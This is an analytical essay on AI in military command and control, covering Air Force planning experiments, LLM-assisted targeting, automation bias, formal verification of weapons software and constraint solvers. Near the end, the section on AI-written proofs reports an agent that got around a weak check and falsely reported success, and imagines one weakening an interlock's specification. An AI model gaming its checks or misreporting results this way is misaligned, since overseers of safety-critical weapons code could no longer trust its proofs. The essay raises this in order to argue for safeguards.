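These figures are hard to reconcile. Ten COAs is about three times as many as three, but Henley says the machines generated 30 times more options. Eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes, but Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that Col. John Ohlund, who leads the project, put the gain at 16-fold. The officials may have been describing different tools or different stages of the work. The software was much faster in every account, so that is the safest conclusion.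 If it was also as accurate as the crews, a crew would get options as good as its own and have most of its time left to examine them.

Henley reports another result that supports both sides. A single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Advocates can point out that developers found the fault within two weeks because real battle managers were using the tool, and that one correction would improve every later recommendation, faster than any training course could improve a whole staff. But the fault had spoiled at least one recommendation in five, and a headquarters using the tool would have kept receiving invalid recommendations until somebody noticed.

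DASH-3 followed in September 2025 with a harder task. American, Canadian and British operators had an hour to solve problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift. People typically took around 19 minutes to produce COAs, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's COAs met that standard (Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations.

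People produced 52 bad plans in every hundred and the tool produced three, but Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution about this gap in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They worked under pressure, with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. A trained staff working on familiar problems would presumably produce good plans more than 48% of the time.

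The organisers' choice is defensible because wars also present people with unfamiliar problems under stress. Operators and software developers received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and weapon data. Many operators forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools retained all of it. Critics of learned models should count reliable recall under pressure as an advantage.

The winning tool's developers, however, had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something the software could use. The "less than a minute" does not include the time for that work. In a real headquarters the data change hourly, so somebody would have to keep cleaning them or build software to do it.

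The comparison also measures the best of several tools against typical human performance. If six tools were equally good and differed only by luck, the top score would still exceed their true average. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team, and then retest the winner on new problems. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the number of COAs used to calculate the 97%.

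Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating COAs is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to produce an executable plan. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time, and errors were independent and nobody caught them, only about 67% of plans would be free of errors. In practice, errors are not independent and people would catch some of them, but the calculation shows why a strong score on one step is weak evidence about the whole process.

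The Air Force began testing tools in combination in May 2026, at the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). The event combined software from the first three DASH events, and Space Force personnel worked in the crews alongside airmen while four allied nations observed (Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*). By July, Ohlund was reporting that early trends showed much faster decisions and that analysis was continuing (Host, 2026, in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). He also mentioned more viable options for commanders, but gave no rate to compare with DASH-3's 97%. That rate would be more informative than another measure of speed, because MASH was the first of these events that could have shown whether errors grow or shrink as one tool passes its output to the next.

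In a more recent DASH event, competing companies' programs ran together through a government-owned "orchestrator" built by the Air Force Research Laboratory (ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). This should make it easier to replace a tool that performs badly, which is important when the policy is to field first and correct later.

### What was inside the tools

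The published accounts of DASH do not establish that learned models produced its results, although it is usually described as a victory for AI. The Air Force has not named the companies or explained how their tools worked. Henley's account of MASH refers to "artificial intelligence and automation software", which could mean almost anything from an LLM to simple scripted automation.

The evidence is mixed on whether the DASH-3 tools used learned models. Ohlund warned that LLMs not trained on military jargon may hallucinate, and said the developers had designed their tools to reduce the risk, which suggests that at least some teams used LLMs. But he also said the tools weighed risk, fuel, time limits and routes, which conventional planning software has long done. A program that produces 300 solutions per problem in an hour might be searching combinations of weapons and targets by fixed rules.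 The winning team's careful preparation of the data would have helped a learned model, but a constraint solver would also have needed something like it.

The policy implications of DASH-3 depend on which kind of software produced the 97%. If it was an LLM, the result is strong evidence against excluding such models from planning. If people translated the guidance and a solver then produced the plans, the result favours conventional code. A mixture is also possible, with an LLM reading the guidance and a solver building the plans. So far, DASH supports the claim that software can help a staff plan faster, and perhaps better, but does not show which kind of software was responsible.

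### Maven in the Iran campaign

There is less doubt that an LLM was used in Operation Epic Fury. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They put the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, about 340 a day.

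This shows that an armed force can run a large campaign with an LLM in its targeting system, and that commanders found it useful enough to keep using, but not how accurate the targeting was. "Generate and prioritise" covers both finding a new target and moving an existing one up a list, and the second is a much smaller responsibility.

Tempo also complicates the comparison with human staff. If a staff nominates 100 targets a day and gets 5% wrong, it makes five mistakes a day. If a staff with software nominates 1,000 and gets 2% wrong, it makes 20, despite its lower error rate. Advocates could reply that a faster campaign may destroy missile launchers before they fire, or end the war sooner. That may well be true, but it is a claim about strategy that a lower error rate per target cannot establish.

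Testing is meant to be one of this approach's two safeguards, but it appears to have been limited in Iran. An Anthropic official's main worry was that the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists, according to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*. Anthropic also did not know how the military was using its tools, and learned only afterwards that the military had used them to help plan the January raid into Venezuela. The military may have run its own tests, but a former senior military official who had worked on fielding AI in combat said use of the tools was becoming "a journey of discovery for the government".

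Criticism grew after the fighting and a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held the hearing at which Chapa, Mysyshyn and Klasing testified. Witnesses warned that AI targeting may exceed people's ability to confirm its output. A week later Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the department had put adoption ahead of governance and that this may have led to faulty operations, as Briseño reports in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (2026).

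### Whether people can check the output

The other safeguard is human judgement, but it can be weakened by *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence or one's own knowledge contradicts it. Patriot crews showed this bias in 2003 after the Army had trained them to trust their software. LLMs may make it worse because they write fluently and give reasons. Defense One describes research from the Wharton business school, published in January 2026, in which people using LLMs spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". Targeting staff may resist it better because they have training and legal duties that ordinary users lack, but they also have less time to check results.

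The DASH-3 participants came to trust the tools more over time. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, an airborne battle manager, was sceptical at first but came to see some of the output as "about 80% solutions", a good starting point for her own work. People should treat a machine's plan as a draft in this way. But her trust grew while the tools were performing well, and a battle manager who has seen many sound drafts will probably read the next one less closely.

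The poor human results in DASH-3 also make human approval of machine plans less reassuring. People under pressure produced viable plans only 48% of the time, so they may also struggle to judge a machine's plan for the same problem. Checking a plan is usually easier than creating one, since a reviewer can look up a missile's range without having had the idea of using it. But an airman who knows nothing about electronic warfare will not notice that the plan relies on the wrong jammer.

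The volume of output also matters. One DASH-2 tool produced 6,000 recommendations in an hour. If one in ten were invalid, reviewers would have to find 600 bad ones. Reading all 6,000 at 30 seconds each would take 50 hours of work, and reviewers who caught 90% of the errors would still let 60 through. If only 70% were valid, as with one DASH-2 tool before its correction, 1,800 would be bad and the same reviewers would miss 180.

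The tools gave about 300 options for each of about 20 problems, but a commander needs only one good plan per problem. Collins reports that the tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. A staff could therefore read the top three for each problem and ignore the rest. That makes 60 plans, and a single reviewer could spend a minute on each. Reviewers could also be strict, because with so many options they would lose almost nothing by rejecting a sound plan on a vague suspicion.

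Ranking may also concentrate bad plans at the top of the list. If a tool ignores clouds, it may rank an infrared-guided missile first on an overcast day because it has left out the missile's main drawback. The top three plans could then contain more errors than the other 297. Reviewers who see only those three need to know what the tool leaves out, and they can learn that only from testing.

Target lists leave less time for review, since each strike needs its own approval. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Ten review teams working around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each target, enough to look at a recent image and perhaps ask a question. At 5,000 targets a day, a rate that Kane and Chaudhry cite from a book on Project Maven, they would have less than three minutes. A statement that a human approved every strike therefore means little without the number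 of reviewers, the time they had and the share of bad targets they rejected.

ARI proposes a legal requirement that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon engages, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for defences that must react faster. Five seconds would let an operator stop a shot at an obvious wrong target, such as a bus, but the Patriot crew had far longer than that and still shot down the Tornado.

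## The case for formally verified software

People review a machine's output poorly during a battle when they are short of time. Advocates of formal verification want to do the checking beforehand. If engineers prove that a program can never take a certain action, nobody has to check for that action in the minute before a missile launch. The method works best on small programs with clear rules, and until recently it was too expensive for almost everything else.

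### A release interlock

One example is an interlock, a switch in the circuit that carries the firing signal to a missile launcher. It has three modes: idle, armed and released. The launcher can fire only in released mode, when the circuit is closed. One officer controls authorisation A and another controls authorisation B, and each can grant or withdraw theirs at any time. The property to prove is that the interlock is never in released mode unless A and B are both in force.

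An engineer's first design might check authorisations only when it receives the arm command. That command moves the interlock from idle to armed if authorisations A and B are both in force, and the release command moves it from armed to released. Granting or withdrawing an authorisation does not change the interlock's state.

A model checker starts from idle mode with neither authorisation in force. It tries all six actions: granting A, withdrawing A, granting B, withdrawing B, arming and releasing. It records each new state, tries all six actions from there, and continues until no new states appear. It can reach a violation in five steps: grant A, grant B, arm, withdraw B, release. The circuit closes even though the second officer has withdrawn permission. The checker prints the sequence so the engineer can see what went wrong.

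One repair is to test both authorisations again on release. That blocks the first sequence, but the checker finds another: grant A, grant B, arm, release, withdraw B. Both authorisations are in force at release, but the circuit stays closed after B is withdrawn, so the launcher could fire its next missile. A better repair is to make the interlock return to idle, which opens the circuit, whenever either officer withdraws authorisation. The interlock then cannot stay armed without both authorisations, so it does not need the test on release.

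Three modes and two values for each of the two authorisations make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. The repaired interlock can reach only six of them: idle with any of the four combinations of authorisations, armed with both in force, and released with both in force. No action leads from these six to any of the others, which include the three forbidden states (released with A missing, B missing, or both missing). This proves the property for runs of any length.

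Testing checks only a sample of these runs. There are 7,776 possible sequences of five actions, and in the first design only eight of them end in a violation. A tester who picked sequences at random would need almost a thousand attempts, on average, to find one. Good testers choose sequences more carefully, but to find this fault they would have to think of an officer withdrawing halfway through, and an engineer who had thought of that would probably have designed for it.

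### From searching states to proving theorems

This search is easy because the interlock has only 12 states. Eight launchers, each with its own interlock, have 12⁸ combined states, or about 430 million. A computer can still search that many, but adding one 32-bit counter could multiply the number by 4.3 billion. This growth is called state explosion, and *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2019) describes it as one of the main weaknesses of model checking.

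Engineers can reduce the number of states they must check by analysing a simplified description of the design instead of the code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that Amazon Web Services adopted model checking because its distributed systems had too many reachable states for tests to find subtle design errors. In systems that large, one-in-a-million events happen every second. But a programmer can still make a mistake when turning a correct design into code.

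Theorem proving can establish a property of the code itself without checking every state. The engineer looks for an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that no action can make false. For the interlock, the invariant is that A and B are both in force whenever the mode is armed or released. The interlock starts in idle mode, where the invariant requires nothing, so the invariant is true at the start. Granting an authorisation cannot make it false. Arming requires both authorisations, and release is possible only from armed mode, where both are already in force. Withdrawing either authorisation returns the interlock to idle. The invariant is therefore always true, and the property follows from it.

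The same short argument would work for an interlock with 20 authorisations, which would have more than three million states. Finding the invariant is the hard part. The original property would not work as one, because it allows the interlock to be armed without B, and the release command would then violate it. The engineer has to notice that the invariant must cover armed mode too. A program called a proof assistant can check every step of the argument, but for decades people had to supply most of the ideas.

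### The seL4 kernel

The best-known product of this method is seL4, a microkernel: the small core of an operating system that has full access to the hardware and keeps other programs apart. A fault in the microkernel can undermine everything running on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe in *seL4* how they proved the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code correct.

"seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel" describes the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of what it does, a detailed specification of how it does it, and the C code. It reports a proof that each lower level behaves only in ways the level above allows. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready to run, while the detailed one has it pick by priority and take turns among programs of equal priority. A specification can therefore leave choices open,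 and a proof can still show that the specification allows every choice the code makes.

If the proof's assumptions hold, the seL4 kernel never crashes, never gets stuck in an endless loop, and always follows its specification, whatever the programs running on it do. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 whitepaper* calls the kernel "bug free" only with respect to that specification.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and the other 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. The proof was 200,000 lines long. In its larger stage, which linked the two specifications, 80% of the effort went into invariants. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for another kernel would take six person-years. By an industry rule of thumb, a demanding security certification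 cost $10,000 per line of code, or $87 million for seL4, and they judged that it would have provided far less assurance than the proof.

Before verification began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code. Verification uncovered another 144. Most were simple slips, such as typos or specification changes that a programmer had missed, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

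The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, later extended the proof to the compiled program, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. It also proved that the kernel enforces its rules about which programs may access what and controls the flow of information between programs. Proofcraft, a company that supports the proofs commercially, reported at the seL4 Summit (2026) that it had extended the security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors. Researchers at UNSW Sydney are still working on a proof that programs cannot leak secrets through the timing of their operations.

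### HACMS and its successors

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a DARPA programme, tested these methods on military vehicles. It first gave a red team of professional hackers six weeks with each vehicle, its documentation and its source code. The hackers found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control.

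Over the next 16 months, researchers replaced much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new software was free of memory errors, which hackers often exploit, and that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The red team had another six weeks with the full source code and could not break in remotely. This result is weaker evidence for formal verification than it appears, because the original quadcopter had no security, and ordinary authentication might have stopped the original attack.

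In the second phase, which was a better test, the researchers put the quadcopter's critical mission software in one partition of a computer and a camera program, running on unverified Linux, in another, with seL4 keeping them apart. Boeing engineers did much the same with the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. This time the red team got root access to the Linux partition, so it could run any code there with full administrator rights. In six weeks it could not get out of the partition or disrupt either vehicle's operation. During one flight it attacked the quadcopter from inside the partition, which destroyed the camera program but did not affect any function needed to fly. Fisher and colleagues report that the Little Bird's safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

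In the last phase, researchers added a verified geofence, which overrides other software to keep a vehicle inside a set area. Neither malware loaded by a malicious maintenance worker nor malware hidden in a new camera could make the Little Bird leave its area.

A failed attack is still only test evidence, and the tests excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct. But few tests are as demanding as giving skilled attackers the source code and control of half the computer. For C2, the main lesson is that a compromised program can be contained. A headquarters could run a large, unproved planning program on the same computer as the code that guards its launchers, and an intruder who took over the planning program could not rewrite that code, though the program could still recommend a terrible plan.

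DARPA followed HACMS with CASE, which aimed to design security in from the start, and then with PROVERS (*Thank you Collins, Bronze sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2025*, seL4 forum). DARPA's *PROVERS* page describes a 42-month programme to make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers and reduce the work of repairing proofs. In September 2025 a PROVERS team led by the aerospace company Collins ran the company's unmodified drone mission software on seL4 in a simulation that included real computing hardware, and the simulated drones completed a surveillance mission. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports that two of the software's applications had to run off the test board because they did not fit on a single processor core and seL4's multicore support was unfinished.

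By September 2026, the PROVERS teams were applying a wider set of tools to the same mission software. These tools generate runtime monitors, and AI agents can use them to write designs, code and proofs. In a separate project, the software company Galois used a tool developed further under PROVERS to verify an existing network driver for a deployed system. But Cofer told a workshop in July that defence and aerospace companies still face barriers to using formal methods, which big technology companies already use at scale (CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026)). A panel at the summit discussed one barrier. Authorities hesitate to require an immature technology, and companies see no market for it until authorities require it, so nobody pays to make it mature.

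### The limits of a proof

The interlock's proof concerns its stored value of B. If an enemy jams the radio message that withdraws B, the stored value does not change and the launcher can still fire.

Errors in the trusted base do occur. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs that his group had found by feeding random programs to C compilers. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, either in a part the proof did not cover or in its description of the hardware. The result also supports verification. CompCert's middle section was proved correct, and six processor-years of testing found none of the errors there that the group had found in the middle section of every other compiler.

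Hardware descriptions remain a weak point. UNSW researchers told the 2026 summit that device datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, and the Galois engineers had based their model of the network device on a datasheet.

Proofs also cannot catch violations of properties that nobody specified. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on AI agents that wrote and verified security software. In one program, the code that derives cryptographic keys had a transposition error but passed every proof. In another, an encoder was correct for only one choice of parameters.

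The interlock's property has a similar gap, because an interlock that never leaves idle mode satisfies it but would be useless in a war. Engineers need a second property, for example that the interlock closes the circuit when both authorisations are in force and an operator gives the arm and release commands. HACMS researchers similarly proved that the quadcopter's motor controller would eventually act on every genuine, well-formed message that reached it, though jamming could still stop messages from arriving.

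Code changes can also invalidate a proof, and the size of a change is a poor guide to the effort of re-verifying it. Small optimisations to seL4 always took little effort to re-verify. One simple new feature took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to prove. But a change to how programs reply to each other, which affected less than 5% of the code, took about a person-year to re-verify because it broke assumptions that much of the proof relied on.

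The work of verification conflicts with the Pentagon's policy of adopting new models within 30 days. A planning tool may change every month, but the rule that two officers must authorise a release might stay the same for years. Fisher and colleagues advise engineers to concentrate on verifying the parts of their code that protect the rest, instead of verifying all of it. In C2, those parts could include the kernel, the release interlock and the code that authenticates orders.

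### Proofs written by AI

Language models can be used to write proofs, even though they can produce convincing but flawed arguments, because a proof checker can catch the flaws. The checker is a fixed program that tests each step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. Klein and colleagues note that a small, simple checker can recheck their proofs independently. People therefore need to trust the checker, but not the model that produced the proof. A human reviewer of 6,000 machine-made plans will miss some of the bad ones, but a sound checker tests every proof with the same rigor.

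An unreliable prover mainly slows verification. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro et al., 2025) models the work as four stages, from writing the code to solving the final proof. If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, completing all four takes 4/δ attempts on average. A model that succeeds half the time needs an average of eight attempts, and one that succeeds a tenth of the time needs 40. The paper's 90,000 trials simulated this formula and did not test a real model, which might repeat the same mistake every time. If the program is wrong, no number of attempts will prove it correct.

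AI provers have improved quickly. In November 2025, *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* reported an agent that proved 30.9% of a set of lemmas (intermediate results) taken from program verification. In 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported a system that combined a language model with conventional proof tools and proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. In July 2026, Kan's *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* reported that an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 had proved, without human help, all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a system for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. It also proved, again without human help, all 217 lemmas needed to verify parts of the Rust programming language's standard library.

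The percentages come from different benchmarks and do not form a single trend, but an agent that proves every lemma in a mature project can do much of the work that used to need specialists. However, human experts had already designed Iris and decided which lemmas it needed. An agent verifying a new kernel would also have to find the invariants. *Vero* (2026) comes closer to this harder task by testing agents on 43 software projects, each with several connected modules. In some tests, the agent must write both the code and the proof. In August, leading agents still fell short on whole projects.

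Engineers at Collins had a similar experience with a smaller system, the temperature control of an infant incubator. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) first gave the written requirements to OpenAI's Codex and asked for contracts, which are precise statements of what each component assumes and guarantees. After 33 minutes and about 19 million tokens of input, Codex had not completed one. The engineers then gave it explicit rules for translating English into contracts and fed the verifier's error messages back to it. Codex then produced more than 40 contracts, along with code that passed every check. The two demonstrations used different versions of the model, so the change of version may explain part of the improvement.

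AI could help most by reducing the work of updating proofs when software changes. The software consultancy Tweag (2026) counts proof maintenance among the biggest burdens of formal proofs, and found that a language model could add a missing lemma in another file by itself, where traditional tools only report an error. In October, *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) described agents that rewrote programs to run faster and proved that the new versions were still correct. Performance improvements are an easier test because the program's intended behaviour stays the same. If agents can also handle changes like the one that took seL4's team a person-year, it could become practical to verify software that changes often.

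Engineers also have to stop agents from cheating. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes an agent that got around a weak check and reported success. An agent that could edit the interlock's property might remove B and prove the rest. Engineers therefore need to settle the specification in advance, keep the checker where the agent cannot alter it, and look for any unproved assumptions the agent has added.

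With those precautions, even Cummings might accept a language model in this role. The model does its work before the software enters service, and the verified program that controls the weapon contains no generative AI. Two runs of the model may produce different programs, but the checker tests each one, and the military deploys only the version it has chosen.

A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a human to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Developers remain accountable for the code and must review it for logical errors and subtle bugs before using it. The requirements Harper describes make no exception for formally verified code.

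Code review could become a bottleneck if agents write code faster than people can read it. Tahat and colleagues argue that the need for verification tools grows as language models generate more code. A proof would let reviewers spend less time looking for coding slips and more on the specification, which is usually shorter than the code. seL4's abstract specification is about a third of the size of its C code, and the interlock's property fits in one sentence. The interlock's reviewer could concentrate on whether two authorisations are enough and what the interlock should do when it loses contact with the officer who holds B.

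## The case for constraint solvers in planning and assignment

A verified interlock can stop a launcher from firing without permission, but it cannot choose which launcher should fire at which missile. Many assignments may obey every rule, and some are much better than others. Constraint solvers search the permitted assignments for the best one. Advocates want solvers to do the planning and assignment work that armed forces have begun giving to language models, because a solver rejects any plan that breaks a stated rule and can often prove that no better plan exists.

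### From a problem to a plan

Engineers describe a problem to a solver in three parts. The *variables* are the choices to make, the *hard constraints* are conditions that every plan must meet, and the *objective* is a number to make as small or as large as possible. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company deciding which warehouses to open. The variables record whether each warehouse opens and what share of each customer's demand it serves. The constraints require the company to meet all demand, stay within each warehouse's capacity and serve no customer beyond a maximum distance. The objective is the total cost. An army choosing supply depots faces much the same problem.

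In air defence, the equivalent is the *weapon–target assignment problem*, which researchers have studied since the 1950s. Each threat j has a value Vⱼ, which represents the harm it would do if it got through. Interceptor i has a probability pᵢⱼ of destroying threat j. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if interceptor i engages threat j and 0 if it does not. The solver looks for the assignment with the smallest expected loss:

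Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

For each threat, the formula multiplies the miss probabilities of the interceptors sent against it to get the probability that the threat survives. It multiplies that probability by the threat's value to get the expected loss, then adds up the expected losses from all threats. A hard constraint prevents any interceptor from engaging two threats.

Suppose a battery with three identical interceptors faces two incoming missiles, A and B. Missile A has a value of 10, and each interceptor fired at it has a 0.8 probability of destroying it. Missile B has a value of 6, and each interceptor fired at it has a 0.6 probability of destroying it.

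| Interceptors on A | Interceptors on B | Loss from A | Loss from B | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.08 | 6.00 | 6.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.96 | 2.96 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.00 | 0.38 | 10.38 |

The best plan sends two interceptors at A and one at B. If only one interceptor can reach A in time, a constraint that at most one interceptor engages A rules out the first two rows. The best remaining plan has an expected loss of 2.96, which is 0.16 more than the original plan. A second launcher within reach of A would avoid that extra expected loss in this engagement.

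The battery may also want to save interceptors for a second wave. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) treats the cost of the weapons as a second objective, which produces a range of efficient plans instead of a single answer. In the example without the reach limit, the lowest expected loss is 8.00 with one interceptor, 4.40 with two and 2.80 with three. The third interceptor reduces the expected loss by 1.60, and the commander has to judge whether to use it for that reduction or keep it for the second wave.

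Four rows are few enough to check by hand, but larger problems have too many plans to list. Solvers commonly use *branch and bound* to rule out plans in bulk. The solver keeps the best plan it has found, divides the other plans into groups, and calculates a bound for each group, which is a loss that no plan in the group can go below. If it has found the plan with a loss of 2.80, it can discard every plan that leaves A alone, because each loses at least 10, and every plan that leaves B alone, because each loses at least 6.

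In harder problems, the solver gets its bounds by relaxing a constraint, such as the rule that an interceptor can't be split between two threats. The relaxed problem is easier to solve, and its best score is at least as good as any real plan's. *Generalized Assignment for Multi-Robot Systems via Distributed Branch-And-Price* (2020) uses this approach to share tasks among robots. When no remaining group of plans could contain a better one, the best plan found is optimal.

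If time runs out before the solver proves a plan optimal, it can still return the best plan it has found and a lower bound on the expected loss of any plan. If the plan's expected loss is 2.96 and the bound is 2.70, the plan is at most 0.26 worse than the best possible one.

A solver can also prove that no plan exists. Gurobi, a commercial solver, can identify a minimal set of conflicting constraints, as Tso and colleagues explain. If a standing order requires two interceptors against A but only one can reach it, Gurobi would return the order and the reach limit, and the staff would know which order to ask permission to waive.

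These proofs are usually weaker than seL4's because no independent proof checker verifies them. Users have to trust the solver's code, which typically works with rounded numbers. But a short separate program can check that a plan obeys every constraint, which matters more for safety than whether the plan is the best available.

### The infrared weapon in cloudy weather

One error in DASH-2, the Air Force's weapon-matching experiment, was proposing an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Such a weapon homes on heat, which cloud can hide. One constraint would exclude all such plans: if weapon i is infrared-guided and cloud hides target j, then xᵢⱼ = 0.

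Suppose one of the battery's three interceptors is infrared-guided and would certainly miss B because of cloud. Software that ignores cloud treats all three interceptors as identical, so it may send the infrared one at B and report an expected loss of 2.80 when the true figure is 6.40. With a constraint that rules out this pairing, the solver sends the infrared interceptor and one other at A, and the third at B. The true expected loss is then 2.80, so the constraint does not reduce performance.

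Before the solver can apply a cloud limit, somebody has to remember that cloud matters, record how each weapon finds its target, supply a current weather report for every target and decide how much cloud is too much. A strict limit rejects good shots through thin cloud, while a loose one allows bad shots. Engineers could instead lower the kill probability in cloud, so that the solver would choose a poor shot only when it had nothing better, but they would then need to know how much to lower it.

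Cloud is only one of many such factors. The Space Force general who described the error told The War Zone that the two-week event was too short to build in checks, and that later versions should account for such factors.

A language model might avoid this mistake without a rule, because it has probably learned about infrared seekers from its training text. A solver has no such background knowledge and could easily make the same mistake without the cloud constraint. But once the constraint is in place and the weather data are right, the solver will never produce that plan again, whereas instructing a language model only makes the mistake less likely.

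### The military record

The best-known success of military planning software is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which American planners used during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes it as AI software designed to optimise the transport of personnel and supplies. Hedberg (2002) reports that Victor Reis, DARPA's director, said DART had repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI within a few months.

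DART's own documentation describes a more modest tool. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*, list maps, graphs, a database and editor for deployment plans, and two simulations that estimated whether ships and aircraft could deliver everything on time. The simulations followed fixed rules. With one setting, a ship that had just begun loading sailed only if it was at least 98% full. By the fourth day 37.5% was enough, and after the tenth day the ship sailed unless it was empty. Planners could see where a plan would fail and change it, but DART did not search for the best plan or prove that a plan was optimal.

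It was still a large improvement. Berliner and colleagues write that planners had often waited days between running a simulation and acting on its results, and that newer tools such as DART cut the wait to minutes. *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), a history of the wider research programme written by BBN, DART's main developer, reports that DART cut routine plan analysis from three days to one. This reduction is smaller, probably because the figure includes more of the staff's own work.

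DART is good evidence that conventional software can help a staff in a crisis, but it provides little evidence about solvers. The same programme began experiments with constraint-based scheduling in 1992. It later combined solvers with formal methods in ITAS, a transport scheduler whose search engine was generated from formal specifications.

The software that scheduled the Gulf airlift is a closer precedent. A typical mission took three days, visited at least seven airfields and cost $280,000, according to *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift*, and the Military Airlift Command averaged more than 100 missions a day. Schedulers had to find aircraft, crews and support for each mission while delivering as much as possible on time. Within three months, the command and Oak Ridge National Laboratory had fielded tools that built the schedule, analysed it and sent it to units around the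 world. These figures show the size of the job, but not how much worse schedules made by hand would have been.

Air forces still have the same kinds of problem. Air Force Reserve Command described the task in DASH-2 as finding "the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target", which is weapon–target assignment. Researchers are also adapting assignment methods to weapons that must coordinate with little communication, as in *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026).

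### Hard problems and rough numbers

Lloyd and Witsenhausen showed in 1986 that weapon allocation is NP-complete, a result cited in *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019). Finding the best assignment is therefore *NP-hard*. Nobody knows a method that solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and such a method could also be used to solve thousands of other hard problems.

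If each of ten interceptors can engage any of ten threats, there are 10 billion possible assignments. A computer that checked a billion per second would finish in ten seconds, but it would need more than three billion years for twenty interceptors and twenty threats.

A natural shortcut is to make the assignment that saves the most, then the next best, and so on. This always finds the best plan when the interceptors are identical, but it can fail when they differ. Suppose the battery has only two interceptors, X and Y. X has a kill probability of 0.8 against either threat, while Y has 0.7 against A and no chance against B. Under the shortcut, X goes to A first because that saves the most. Y is then useful only against A as well, and the expected loss is 6.60. Assigning Y to A and X to B would reduce the loss to 4.20.

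The problem is much easier when every interceptor takes a different threat and each pairing has a fixed cost. The Hungarian method can then find the best assignment in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the problem's size. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, point out that fixed costs ignore how simultaneous engagements affect each other. They also describe auction methods, in which interceptors bid for targets. These methods work when communications are poor but do not guarantee the best plan.

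NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Many practical problems are far easier, but it is difficult to tell in advance which ones. *FrontierOR* (2026) reports that changing a problem's structure, such as the layout of its sites, can change Gurobi's running time by orders of magnitude even when the problem stays about the same size. *Optimal Solutions for the Moving Target Vehicle Routing Problem via Branch-and-Price* (2026) proves that its method for finding a first plan will either succeed or report "in finite time" that no plan exists, but a Patriot crew with one minute to decide needs a guarantee that the answer will arrive within that minute.

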